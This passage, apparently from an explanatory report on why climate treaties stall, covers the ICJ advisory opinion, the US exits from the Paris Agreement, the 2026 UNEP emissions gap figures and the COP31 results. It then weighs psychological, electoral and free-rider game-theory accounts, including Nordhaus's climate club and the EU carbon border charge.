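The judges rejected the argument by several large emitters that the content of a pledge is entirely up to the country that writes it. They held that each pledge must reflect the country's highest possible ambition, and that the pledges taken together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. A country must also make serious efforts to carry out its pledge. On this reading, a government breaks the rules if it files a target and ignores it, but not if it tries hard and falls short. The judges added that a state may commit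 a wrongful act by failing to restrain fossil fuels, including by granting exploration licences and subsidies.

A state that breaks these duties must stop, and it may owe compensation to the countries it has injured. To get compensation, a country must show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the wrongful act and its loss. The judges thought this difficult but possible. The same difficulty in tracing losses to particular acts makes climate harm hard to recognize outside court.

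The opinion is advisory, so nobody can sue based on it alone. A case before the court needs the consent of both states in some form, and the United States, China and Russia do not accept the court's general jurisdiction. National judges and negotiators can still draw on the opinion. Current pledges clearly fail the judges' standard as a group, since they leave warming far above 1.5°C. But the judges gave no formula for dividing the shortfall, so each government can still say that others should make it up.

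### The American exits

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. The first withdrawal took effect in November 2020. President Biden reversed it with a letter sent in his first hours in office, and the country rejoined thirty days later. President Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) reports that his administration argues the international system burdens Americans unfairly. At home, the administration has ordered coal plants to stay open longer than planned, ended tax credits for solar and wind projects, and reversed the Environmental Protection Agency's finding that greenhouse gases threaten human health.

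The US exit from the UNFCCC, due in 2027, matters more in the long run, although the 1992 treaty obliges the United States to do very little. Only members of the UNFCCC can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the UNFCCC first. The Senate consented to the UNFCCC in 1992, and American lawyers disagree about whether that consent would still count. If it would not, returning to the Paris Agreement, which took thirty days in 2021, would first require a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

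### Emissions and pledges in 2026

The UN Environment Programme's yearly Emissions Gap Report compares what countries have promised with what the temperature goals require. The latest edition, published on 21 October 2026, puts global emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that converts all greenhouse gases to the warming effect of carbon dioxide (executive summary, reprinted in part in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report*, 2026).

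That is 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in the total, which Down To Earth's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026) gives as plus or minus 5.5 billion. It does not show that emissions have peaked. Emissions from coal, oil and gas rose by between 0.4% and 1.1%, Carbon Brief reports. Land-use emissions fell by about half a billion tonnes, partly because 2024 had been an exceptional year for wildfires, and this offset the rise. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to the UNEP report, notes that land-use emissions are highly uncertain and swing from year to year.

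Over the longer term, emissions growth has slowed, averaging 0.8% a year since 2016, less than half the earlier rate. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion. Among the six largest emitters in 2025, emissions rose in the United States, China and Indonesia and fell in India, Russia and the European Union, according to preliminary figures in NDTV (2026). The American increase of 133 million tonnes was by far the largest of any country, and came from higher electricity demand and a rebound in coal power.

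UNEP also projects warming by 2100 under different assumptions, and the table gives its three latest sets of projections. The first two come from PBL, and the third from Mail & Guardian (2026).

| UNEP report | If current policies continue | If countries also carry out their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | up to 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

A change of method accounted for 0.1°C of the apparent progress in 2025. The 2026 figure for pledges is worse because UNEP replaced the American pledge with current American policies. Anne Olhoff, the report's lead author, also cited upward revisions of past emissions. If countries met their long-term net-zero targets as well, UNEP would expect about 2.1°C of warming. The UNFCCC estimates 1.7 to 2.3°C for that case.

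Removing the American pledge narrowed the gap between what governments promise and what their policies will deliver, as Mail & Guardian notes, although governments had hardly brought their policies any closer to their promises. The gap between pledges and the 1.5°C goal also shrank because UNEP changed its benchmark. UNEP now puts that gap at 16 billion tonnes in 2035, compared with 25 billion under last year's benchmark, which it replaced because it assumed cuts starting in 2020 that never happened. The new pathway lets warming peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C and has about a 50% chance of bringing it back to 1.5°C by 2100. To follow it, countries would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but their pledges amount to 11 to 15%. They would also have to remove some 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, about eight years' worth of current emissions, and UNEP is unsure whether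 this is possible.

Six members of the G20 group of large economies will probably meet their 2030 targets without outside help: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye. India is on track even though UNEP expects its emissions to rise, because its target limits emissions relative to the size of its economy. The European Union is not on the list, although its emissions are falling. Rogelj says the countries on track have typically chosen targets that allow much higher emissions than they were already heading for.

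UNEP reports that solar capacity has grown seven times faster since 2015 than its 2015 scenarios projected. The case for a regime without binding targets depends partly on how much credit the Paris Agreement deserves for this growth. The American government had a statement printed in the UNEP report saying that it "does not endorse or agree with its analysis or conclusions".

### What COP31 adopted and what it left open

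Delegates in Antalya failed to agree on a joint statement, known as a cover decision. Any determined group can block one, because the members of the UNFCCC have never agreed on voting rules and so decide by consensus. This time the objectors included some of the governments that want the most action. The European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands rejected a draft that did not mention fossil fuels and kept a call for very large-scale carbon capture, Mail & Guardian reported. The EU said consensus was no justification for a weak text and the draft could make carbon capture look like a substitute for cutting emissions, according to Down To Earth.

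Without the cover decision, the existing obligations remain unchanged. Delegates also adopted 46 separate decisions, which Daily Sabah, a newspaper from the host country, presents as evidence that cooperation continues. They agreed how to move the Adaptation Fund, which pays for projects such as sea walls and drought-resistant crops in poorer countries, from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement. They planned trials of indicators that measure how well countries are adapting, and a platform to help the least developed countries carry out their adaptation plans. They extended until 2029 a programme on the "just transition", meaning help for workers and communities that depend on fossil fuels. Other decisions covered carbon markets and the next two years of climate finance talks.

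Most of these decisions concern money, measurement and procedure. Delegates could not agree on a baseline for an earlier promise to triple adaptation finance by 2035, so nobody can check whether it has tripled. They also postponed the decision on whether to extend the Mitigation Work Programme, which governments set up in 2021 to speed up emission cuts this decade. The next COP opens in Addis Ababa on 8 November 2027.

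## The view that gradual and disputed harm does not move states

The delegates who failed to agree in Antalya did not dispute that people are warming the planet. On one view, they could put off expensive decisions because too few people at home were frightened. Its supporters cite psychological research on worry and political science research on elections, and they also claim that states build strong international regimes mainly after disasters. The psychological part of the argument has the most experimental support, while the historical claim depends on a handful of cases.

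### How people come to feel at risk

Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, argues that feelings, and especially worry, are "the wellspring of action". She thinks people worry much more about harm they have suffered themselves than about harm they have read about, usually in numbers that experts supply.

She supports this with an experiment in which volunteers chose between two decks of cards and then drew one card for real money. Every card in the first deck paid $9. In the second, nine cards in ten paid $10 and the rest paid nothing, so the average payout was the same. Only 24% of volunteers who turned over as many cards as they liked before choosing preferred the first deck, compared with 72% of those who saw pie charts of each deck's contents. People who sample the cards themselves may never see one that pays nothing (the chance of that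 is nearly one half after seven draws), and those who do see one give more weight to their latest draws, which are mostly good.

The result fits the view slightly awkwardly, because the people who read a description were the cautious ones, which suggests that readers of an IPCC report would be cautious too. Weber replies that most people judge warming by experience, and that they usually follow their feelings when these conflict with analysis. Most places have rarely had terrible weather that people would blame on emissions. Climate scientists worry more partly because some of them have watched the changes in the Arctic or on Pacific islands.

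Concern based on experience is also volatile. People give a rare event too little weight until it happens, then too much just afterwards. Even then, a hurricane will raise concern about warming only if the public connects the two. People can nearly always dispute that connection, and companies have paid to help them do so.

Distance in time weakens the feeling further. Weber cites research by Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, who found that people picture distant events in abstract terms and imminent ones in concrete terms. A coastal flood forty years away is a statistic, but a higher fuel price comes out of this month's pay. Slow change is also hard to notice at all, as she explains in Weber (2010), *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?*

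The psychologist Daniel Gilbert made a similar case in a Los Angeles Times essay, which Random House also posted as *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006) on the blog for one of his books. He argued that human brains evolved to respond to threats with four features that terrorism has and warming lacks. The first is intention: "Global warming isn't trying to kill us, and that's a shame." Americans worried more about anthrax, which killed almost nobody in a normal year, than about influenza, which killed at least a quarter of a million people worldwide. Warming also breaks no moral rule that people feel strongly about, and it threatens the future more than the present. Finally, it is not sudden. Gilbert compared it to traffic in Los Angeles, which residents let thicken over decades although they would have rioted if it had happened in a day. His essay was an opinion piece that reported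 no experiments, so his list is best read as a set of hypotheses.

Worry also has limits as a motive. Weber describes a study in which Argentine farmers who read a bad seasonal forecast worried more about the climate and less about politics, although the political risk had not changed. People also tend to take one protective step and then stop. Farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or buy crop insurance. She therefore concludes only that public worry may be "necessary but not sufficient" for action on warming. She expects that damage will eventually teach people to worry, but "such lessons may arrive too late for corrective action".

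### What voters reward

Politicians who want to be re-elected have reason to care about what voters notice. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending in the three years before each US presidential election from 1988 to 2004 with the vote for the president's party. They covered nearly all of the country's roughly 3,100 counties and allowed for each county's usual leanings and the national mood in each year. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in a county, or one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. They detected no gain from spending on preparedness, such as flood defences.

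Yet preparedness was the better investment. They estimated that a dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year cycle and about $15 over its lifetime. The margin of error on the $15 estimate implies a range of roughly $3 to $27, though even $3 would be a good return. They wrote that "voters seem interested only in the cure". Over the period, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

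Their explanation fits the theory of illegible harm less well than their main result does. They tested for shortsightedness and found little sign of it, since relief given in the year before the election won about as many votes as relief spread over three years. Voters rewarded only payments to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops. Grants that helped a whole community, for example by clearing debris, won no votes even though they followed a disaster that everybody had seen. So voters may prefer a cheque of their own to a benefit they share, which is closer to the logic of free riding.

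Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute that voters are indifferent to prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021, and 69% would put prevention before relief, while 20% would put relief first. They also asked how likely people would be to re-elect an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Spending on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending on relief. American voters had also approved nine of 11 state legislative referendums on disaster preparedness, which matters because people often support in surveys what they won't pay for.

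These findings are compatible with the election results. Survey respondents were told how much the governor had spent and on what, but in real life few people hear about a levee that held. Gilens and colleagues also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. If that is right, the public can value prevention and still not reward it, because nobody shows them the prevention or the damage it averted. Gilens and colleagues caution that climate policy is unusually polarised, so support for flood defences may not carry over to emission cuts.

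### Crises and policy windows

The best-known account of how shocks lead to policy is the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and the political mood develop largely separately, and that a major reform becomes possible when someone joins them. He called the short period when this can happen a policy window. A disaster or a change of government can open one, but advocates who have no proposal ready usually miss it.

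Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, extend this idea to relations between states. They write that "International governance regimes have rarely emerged from foresight alone" and expect the same of AI. In their account, a rare and highly visible shock draws attention, changes what leaders stand to lose, and lets a few officials get past the usual vetoes. Eventually attention fades and the old interests regroup.

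Proponents of this view cite Chernobyl as a disaster that broke a Cold War deadlock. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted two binding conventions, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping each other in an emergency. The International Atomic Energy Agency had already issued voluntary guidelines on both subjects, so the drafters had texts to work from, much as Kingdon would predict. But the new duties demanded little of states and did not require them to close any reactors. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which followed in 1994, relies on review by other members and has no penalties.

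After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board to monitor the global financial system, and supervisors agreed on Basel III, a set of rules on how much capital banks must hold. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that this response was fast because all the major economies suffered at once, experts understood how the damage spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act. Most large financial centres now follow Basel III. But it is not a treaty and has legal force only where national authorities write it into their own rules, so even this crisis did not produce a binding international agreement on banking.

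A climate disaster would meet few of those conditions. A flood damages one country and leaves its competitors unharmed, and scientists can only estimate the probability that warming caused it. The UNFCCC gives states a place to negotiate, but its members decide by consensus, so even in a crisis no one can overrule objectors.

The paper's evidence also doesn't establish its historical claim that regimes "rarely" come from foresight. All three of its case studies are crises (the third is described below), so they show only what can follow a crisis. Testing the claim would require a list of regimes and a count of how many followed a disaster.

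### The argument in steps

Put together, the case runs as follows.

1. People act more readily on harm they have experienced, or that seems sudden, near or deliberate, than on harm that experts describe to them.
2. Climate harm is mostly gradual, distant and open to dispute about its cause.
3. Most people therefore worry about it less than the evidence warrants.
4. Governments accept costly international obligations only when worried citizens or officials make inaction riskier for them than action.
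5. Governments will therefore not accept costly climate obligations until a disaster makes the harm legible.

Premise 4 most needs proof. It infers how states behave from how individuals think, and none of the studies above tests that inference. The card players were deciding for themselves, and the American voters were judging domestic spending, not a treaty. Weber includes public officials among those who show too little concern, but almost all her evidence is about private individuals, and ministries, unlike most individuals, employ people to think about future events.

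The word "only" in premise 4 is also too strong. Governments accepted binding trade rules in 1994, with a court-like procedure and authorised retaliation, because they expected to gain from them, and no catastrophe pushed them into it. A defender can narrow the premise to agreements that impose burdens now to avoid harm later. The narrower premise is more plausible and still covers climate.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that only a disaster could raise worry far enough. Weber herself doubts this, since she recommends showing people vivid simulations of what warming would do to places they know.

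### Objections and replies

Governments have sometimes acted on a forecast. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. States adopted the Vienna Convention on ozone in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. They adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the hole. Defenders of the view can reply that the 1985 convention required little beyond research and cooperation, and that the 1987 protocol only required rich countries to halve their use of the main chemicals. States agreed to phase out those chemicals in 1990, once the cause was clear. That sequence fits the view fairly well, although substitutes also improved during those years. The Kigali Amendment of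 2016, which limits another family of cooling gases and followed no disaster, is harder to reconcile with it.

A second objection is that some disasters have led to very little international action. In May 2017 WannaCry, software that locks a computer's files until the owner pays, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and forced British hospitals to cancel operations. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but Wilkinson and colleagues concede that the attack led to hardly any new international governance, because no institution had jurisdiction. They credit the attack with clarifying that hospitals are off limits, but states had already written the relevant UN norms in 2015.

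COVID-19 is a more serious problem for the view. Officially counted deaths exceed 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19 to 36 million. The harm was obvious to everyone, yet governments mostly responded to it separately. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, more than five years after the emergency began, and left its most contested part, on sharing virus samples and vaccines, for further talks.

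Wilkinson and colleagues reply that a crisis provides an opening but does not guarantee action. The outcome depends on how leaders describe the event, whether people accept those in charge, whether institutions are ready, and whether the main players' interests align. This is sensible, but it makes the thesis hard to test, because a defender can blame any failure on poor preparation. It also leaves unclear how much the disaster itself contributes, since interests must align as well.

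Officials also read the scientific reports, whatever the public sees. In 2021 their own governments approved the IPCC's statement that human influence on warming is "unequivocal". The usual reply is that an official who understands the danger still has to persuade a finance minister whose voters would feel the cost at once. That may well be true, but then the obstacle is the minister's incentives, and the official's perception of the harm has little to do with it.

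Differences between countries are also hard for this view to explain. In *We are the villain* (Los Angeles Times, 2006), a collection of letters answering Gilbert, a Californian reader pointed out that Europeans paid more than twice as much for petrol as Americans, bought fuel-efficient cars and drove less, though their brains are presumably the same. The example is weaker than it looks, because European fuel taxes mostly began as a way of raising money. But a trait that all humans share cannot explain why the European Union accepted Kyoto's limits and the United States refused them, even if it could explain why every country does less than the evidence warrants.

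### What would count for and against the view

Researchers have tested parts of the view in the laboratory and in the field. Observations of this kind would support it:

- Countries that suffer damage they blame on warming accept costlier commitments than similar countries that escaped it.
- Members of environmental treaties add expensive duties soon after disasters and hardly ever in quiet periods.
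- Governments with alarmed voters commit to deep cuts even when rival governments promise nothing.

These would count against it:

- Governments adopt an expensive treaty on the strength of forecasts alone.
- Voters stay alarmed for years and their government's negotiating position does not change.
- After a disaster that it blames on warming, a government builds sea walls and pays compensation but does not cut emissions any faster.

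A government that builds a sea wall can be as frightened as the theory requires and still do nothing to slow climate change, because the wall protects its own coast, while every other country shares the benefit of its emission cuts.

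## The view that free riding defeats climate treaties

A country's share of the benefit from its own emission cuts depends mostly on its size, and is small even for the largest countries. The economist William Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, estimated that if a tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide, about $21 of it falls outside the United States. An American government that counts only American losses would therefore pay no more than $4 to prevent $25 of harm, which gives it good reason to free ride. Nordhaus accepts that lobbying, difficult science and a poorly informed public also hold climate policy back, but in *The New York Review of Books* he called free riding the fundamental reason for the lack of progress.

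### A treaty among a hundred identical countries

A government can tax polluters in its own country whether they agree or not. No government stands above states, so a treaty binds only those that choose to join, and they can usually leave. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) asked what treaties can achieve under that condition. He studied *self-enforcing agreements*, which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He modeled countries that decide once and countries that deal with each other indefinitely. In both models, a treaty improves little on having none when many countries share the resource. The much simpler version below shows why.

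Suppose each of N identical countries either cuts its emissions or does not. A cut costs the country that makes it c and gives every country, including that one, a benefit of b, where b < c < Nb. A country that cuts alone therefore loses, while the world as a whole gains.

If m countries cut emissions, every country receives mb, and those that cut also pay c. Whatever the others do, cutting changes a country's payoff by b − c, which is negative. So no country cuts and each gets zero, although each would get Nb − c if all of them cut. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

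Now suppose k countries sign a treaty and do whatever is best for them as a group. Each member's emissions cut costs the group c and brings its members a total benefit of kb, so they cut if kb is greater than c and otherwise do nothing. The self-enforcing treaty has the smallest number of members for which kb exceeds c.

Suppose there are N = 100 countries, and each cut costs the country that makes it c = 2.5 and brings every country b = 1. A treaty of two achieves nothing, because a cut would bring the pair only 2. In a treaty of three, each cut brings the members 3 in total, so all three cut. Each member then gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and each of the 97 outsiders gets 3 without cutting. A member that left would drop from 0.5 to zero, because the other two would stop cutting, so all three stay. An outsider that joined would get 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 instead of 3, so it stays out. A treaty of four does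 not last, because any member can leave and move from 1.5 to 3, knowing that the other three will keep cutting.

If a cut costs 59.5, the same reasoning gives a treaty of sixty.

| | c = 2.5 | c = 59.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the self-enforcing treaty | 3 | 60 |
| Payoff to each member | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Payoff to each outsider | 3 | 60 |
| Payoff to a member that leaves | 0 | 0 |
| Payoff to an outsider that joins | 1.5 | 1.5 |
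| Payoff to every country if all 100 cut | 97.5 | 40.5 |
| World's gain as a share of the gain if all cut | 3% | 60% |

The treaty of sixty achieves most of the possible gain, but each member is only 0.5 better off than with no treaty. Each outsider gets 60, more than the 40.5 it would get if everyone cut, so outsiders have no reason to want everyone to join. Membership is large here only because cutting is so expensive that a smaller group would not find it worthwhile. When cutting is cheap and the world has the most to gain from cooperating, only three countries cut.

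Real governments can also choose how much to cut. In Nordhaus's version, a country acting alone sets a carbon price (the amount an emitter pays per tonne) equal to the global damage per tonne multiplied by its share of world output. The average price, weighted by output, is the global damage per tonne times the sum of the squared shares. For ten equal countries that sum is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1, so they charge a tenth of the price that would be best for them collectively. For the real distribution of national incomes, Nordhaus gets about 12% of the best price.

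In his version, treaties improve on this only slightly. As a group grows, the carbon price that is best for the group moves further from the price that is best for any one member, so members are more tempted to leave. Only groups of two or three are stable. Ten identical countries would form five pairs, and each pair would set a price twice what a country would set alone, which is a fifth of the best price for all ten.

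### Why visible harm may not be enough

Frightening governments raises b, because they then believe that each cut prevents more damage. Suppose a disaster persuades them that b is 1 rather than 0.5. With c at 2.5, the self-enforcing treaty then needs three members instead of six, so fewer countries cut. This perverse result comes from the model's all-or-nothing choice and is a poor forecast of what governments would do. Nordhaus's version gives a more sensible answer. If every country doubles its estimate of the damage, each doubles its carbon price, and emissions fall. But the price worth charging for the world as a whole also doubles, so the average price is still about 12% of it.

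Visible harm therefore helps, but each country still has a reason to leave most of the work to others. The dilemma ends if b rises above c, or if cutting becomes cheap enough that c falls below b, because each country would then cut for its own sake. It also ends if something changes the form of the game, as a known threshold for catastrophe might.

The early record of national targets fits this account. After a 1988 conference in Toronto called for global carbon dioxide emissions to fall by 20% by 2005, Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to cut their own emissions by that much, but none did. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, attributes the failures to the high cost of acting alone and the small benefit to the country that does. Domestic lobbying could also have caused them, so this record does not distinguish between the two explanations.

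### Penalties that outsiders would feel

Penalties are subject to the trade-off between ambition, participation and compliance described earlier. Barrett warns that if negotiators added stiff penalties, governments might accept only targets they were sure of meeting.

Even so, penalties can work, and his example is the World Trade Organization. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel. After two panels ruled against the United States, the European Union was entitled to retaliate and drew up tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as citrus fruit from Florida. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to start in December 2003, less than a year before a presidential election. The EU could aim its threat at the United States alone, but countries that limit climate change cannot withhold the benefit from a single country.

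Penalties can make joining worthwhile if they come from outside the climate problem. Suppose, in the hundred-country example with c at 2.5, that each member's tariffs cost every outsider 0.05. Before tariffs, joining costs an outsider 1.5 on balance, because its cut costs 2.5 and it gets back 1. With ten members, the tariffs on an outsider add up to only 0.5, so it stays out. With more than thirty, the tariffs exceed 1.5 and every remaining country gains by joining. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, describes this change as turning membership into something close to a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what enough of the others do. The hard part is then getting the first thirty to join. If a cut costs 59.5, the same tariffs can't make joining worthwhile, because joining costs 58.5 on balance and the tariffs of 99 members add up to only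 4.95.

Members of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer threatened countries that stayed out with a ban on trade in the chemicals it controlled, and Barrett reports that they never had to impose the ban. But those chemicals were a few products from one industry, whereas making nearly anything emits some carbon dioxide.

### The climate club

Nordhaus proposed a blunter penalty in 2015. Members of his *climate club* would keep their domestic carbon prices above an agreed minimum, through a tax, an emissions market or both. They would charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, whatever the goods' carbon content. He reasoned that all of a country's emissions harm others, and only some come from making exports.

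To test the idea, he divided the world into 15 regions and estimated each region's cost of cutting emissions, the damage avoided, and the gains and losses from tariffs. He tried 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices between $12.50 and $100 a tonne with eleven tariff rates from zero to 10%. For each version, he looked for a set of members that no group of regions would want to change by joining or leaving together.

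He illustrates the tariff with the American decision, assuming that the other rich countries have joined at $25 a tonne. With no tariff, the United States would gain $7.0 billion a year by staying out, because it would spend $0.3 billion on cuts and avoid $7.3 billion of damage, mostly through the other countries' cuts. If it joined, it would spend $11.9 billion and avoid $10.7 billion, a loss of $1.2 billion, so it would stay out. A 4% tariff would cost it $15.6 billion a year outside the club and bring it $36.7 billion inside. It would then end up $35.5 billion ahead by joining and $8.6 billion behind by refusing. Most of that difference is the gain from taxing other outsiders, which would shrink as they joined. Once the club was nearly complete, the losses a country would suffer by leaving would keep it together.

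Across the 44 versions, no region joined without a tariff. At carbon prices up to $25, a tariff of 2 or 3% brought in nearly every region. At $50, a 5% tariff captured more than 90% of the possible economic gain. At $100, even a 10% tariff left some regions outside. A large country that would charge a tenth of the club's price on its own has to raise its price by $22.50 to join a $25 club and by $90 to join a $100 club. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply over that range, while the tariff stays the same.

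The club therefore works least well when the harm from emissions is greatest. If every region joined, a carbon price of $50 would cut emissions to 36% below what they would otherwise have been, and a price of $100 would cut them by 72%. These estimates use data from 2011, and clean technology has become much cheaper since then, so each price would probably achieve more now. But reaching net zero, where removals balance any remaining emissions, would take more than this club could easily enforce.

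Nordhaus also tested the Kyoto Protocol by starting his model with the countries that had targets and setting the tariff to zero. Every run ended with no cooperation, and he concluded that the protocol was "doomed from the start". Kyoto did better in practice, as thirty-six countries kept their targets to the end and complied, though most had to do little. The countries in the model have no reason to stay in the agreement except economic gain.

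The club also depends on outsiders not retaliating. Nordhaus assumed they would not, and proposed changing trade law to forbid it. Barrett had already warned that more severe penalties tend to be less credible. He also doubted that countries would accept a few powerful states deciding everyone else's obligations, and thought a trade war might follow. Nordhaus shared some of this concern. He offered the club as an extended example and wrote that the benefit to the climate had to justify the danger to open trade.

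### Payments and repeated dealings

Barrett argues that rich countries' payments to others for cutting emissions achieve almost nothing on their own if a treaty has to enforce itself, because each rich country can free ride on the others' payments just as it could on their emissions cuts. The Montreal Protocol did compensate developing countries, but the rich countries then had to find a way to make one another pay.

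Nordhaus adds that payments can lead to endless bargaining. Suppose three regions gain 300 from cooperating and share it equally, 100 each. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a split of 150 each, which leaves the other with nothing. His example assumes that a majority can impose a division, so the UNFCCC's consensus rule would prevent this particular instability.

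*Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* describes a scheme in which members pay into a fund at the start and later get money back according to how much they cut emissions. A member that stops cutting loses its refund, so it has a reason to continue. Governments would still have to be willing to make the first payment.

Repeated dealings could also deter free riding. Governments meet every year, so they can reward cooperation and punish cheating, and economists have shown that this can in principle sustain full cooperation among patient players. But withholding cuts punishes everyone. Suppose all hundred countries are cutting at a cost of 2.5 and one stops, which gains it 1.5. If the other 99 stopped for a year in response, each would give up 96.5. They would do better to forgive the offender, and it knows that. A milder response does less damage, but it still harms countries that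 kept their word. Nordhaus thinks such threats can sustain cooperation among a few countries but will fail among many. Some political scientists make the more basic objection that governments do not set their climate policies by watching what others do.

### Europe's border charge

The European Union has a limited version of a trade penalty. Since 1 January 2026, its carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) has charged importers for the emissions from making iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, electricity and hydrogen abroad. Importers pay by buying certificates at a price based on the allowances that factories in the EU already need for their own emissions. The charge is meant to keep emissions from shifting to places with looser rules, which is known as carbon leakage. Companies that import less than 50 tonnes a year of the metals, fertiliser and cement are exempt. According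 to Mondaq's *Operationalisation And Simplification Of The EU CBAM*, this exempts about 90% of importers, but the charge still covers at least 99% of the emissions. SteelOrbis' *CBAM implementation begins smoothly* (2026) reported that steel made up 98% of the tonnage declared in the first six days, with Turkey, China and India among the main suppliers.

The charge resembles a club because importers can deduct a carbon price already paid abroad. Suppose making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide, the EU price is €80 and the exporting country charges €20. Leaving aside the adjustment for European producers' free allowances, the importer owes 2 × (80 − 20), or €120. If the exporting country raised its price to €80, the importer would owe nothing and that country's treasury would collect the full €160. SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under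 CBAM* explains that the foreign scheme must cover goods sold at home as well as exports, and that the deduction counts only what producers paid after any free allowances or refunds. A government therefore has to charge its whole steel industry to keep the revenue from the part that sells to Europe.

The rules recognise carbon pricing in countries including China, India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Turkey. The charge encourages trading systems like Turkey's, but the recognition does not show that the charge caused Turkey to create one. Iceland and Norway will apply the same charge at their borders from 1 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU’s carbon border policy, expanding impact zone*. Both already belong to the EU's carbon market, so their adoption of the charge is weak evidence that it attracts new members.

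On 1 December 2026 the EU's governments and Parliament provisionally agreed to extend the charge from 2028 to 417 more products, mostly goods with a high steel or aluminium content. The Council and Parliament still have to adopt the deal formally. SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension* gives the yearly value of covered imports as €111 billion now and €265 billion after the change. The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to tighten carbon rules with new taxes on imports* notes that the deal also lets the EU exempt goods temporarily after a sustained rise in prices. The exemption illustrates Barrett's point about credibility, since a charge on imports also hurts the buyers who need them.

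Barrett and Nordhaus both expected this kind of charge to do little to stop free riding. Barrett thought it could curb leakage and encourage some countries to join a treaty, but that the basic incentive to free ride would remain. Nordhaus pointed out that the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a border charge hardly affects its coal plants. Exporters can also avoid the charge by "resource shuffling". Mondaq's *EU’s CBAM Downstream Extension And Anti-Circumvention Amendments* (2026) explains that a company with several plants can send the output of its cleanest one to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, leaving total emissions unchanged. The December deal includes measures against this. The charge has applied for less than a year, too short a time to see whether it changes policy abroad.

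### Assumptions that critics reject

Cutting emissions can also give a country benefits that others don't share, such as cleaner air or cheaper power. If the example includes such a private benefit, p, a country will cut on its own whenever b + p exceeds c. With b at 1 and c at 2.5, any p above 1.5 ends the dilemma. The spread of cheap solar power suggests that some cuts already meet this condition. The EU's record is harder for the theory to explain. In 2007 the EU promised to cut emissions by 20% from their 1990 level by 2020 whatever others did, and by 2020 they were about 30% lower. The collapse of eastern European industry and the pandemic both contributed, and some production moved abroad, but a pure free rider would not have made the promise. Free riding may matter most for cuts that are still expensive, as in steel and cement, which the border charge covers.

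Countries also differ in size, so a treaty with few members can still achieve a lot if they have large economies. In Nordhaus's version, a group cuts at a rate equal to its share of world output times the best rate for the world. Three of a hundred equal countries would therefore cut at only 3% of the best rate, but three that produced half of world output would cut at half of it. Nordhaus expects large economies to pair up, and suggested that the 2014 climate agreement between China and the United States might be an example. Differences between countries can also make agreement harder. South Africa, whose economy uses a lot of carbon, joined only 45% of the clubs with tariffs in his model, compared with 88% for Canada.

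Others question whether countries need a single treaty. *Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods* reports a model in which players in several overlapping groups cooperate more than players in one group, partly because they learn what cooperation is worth. Nordhaus's five pairs of countries also do better than ten countries acting separately, but they reach only a fifth of the best price. Several small agreements might therefore help a good deal and still leave most of the gap.

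The assumption that a state acts as one person with fixed interests is the hardest to defend. Nordhaus says he leaves out partisan, ideological and short-sighted behaviour. The United States has moved in and out of the Paris Agreement faster than its costs and benefits from cutting emissions could have changed, and each switch followed a change of president. Free riding can explain why no American government has offered cuts as large as the temperature goals require, but not the reversals, which depend on who gains and who loses inside the country.

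## The view that organised opponents inside countries prevent action

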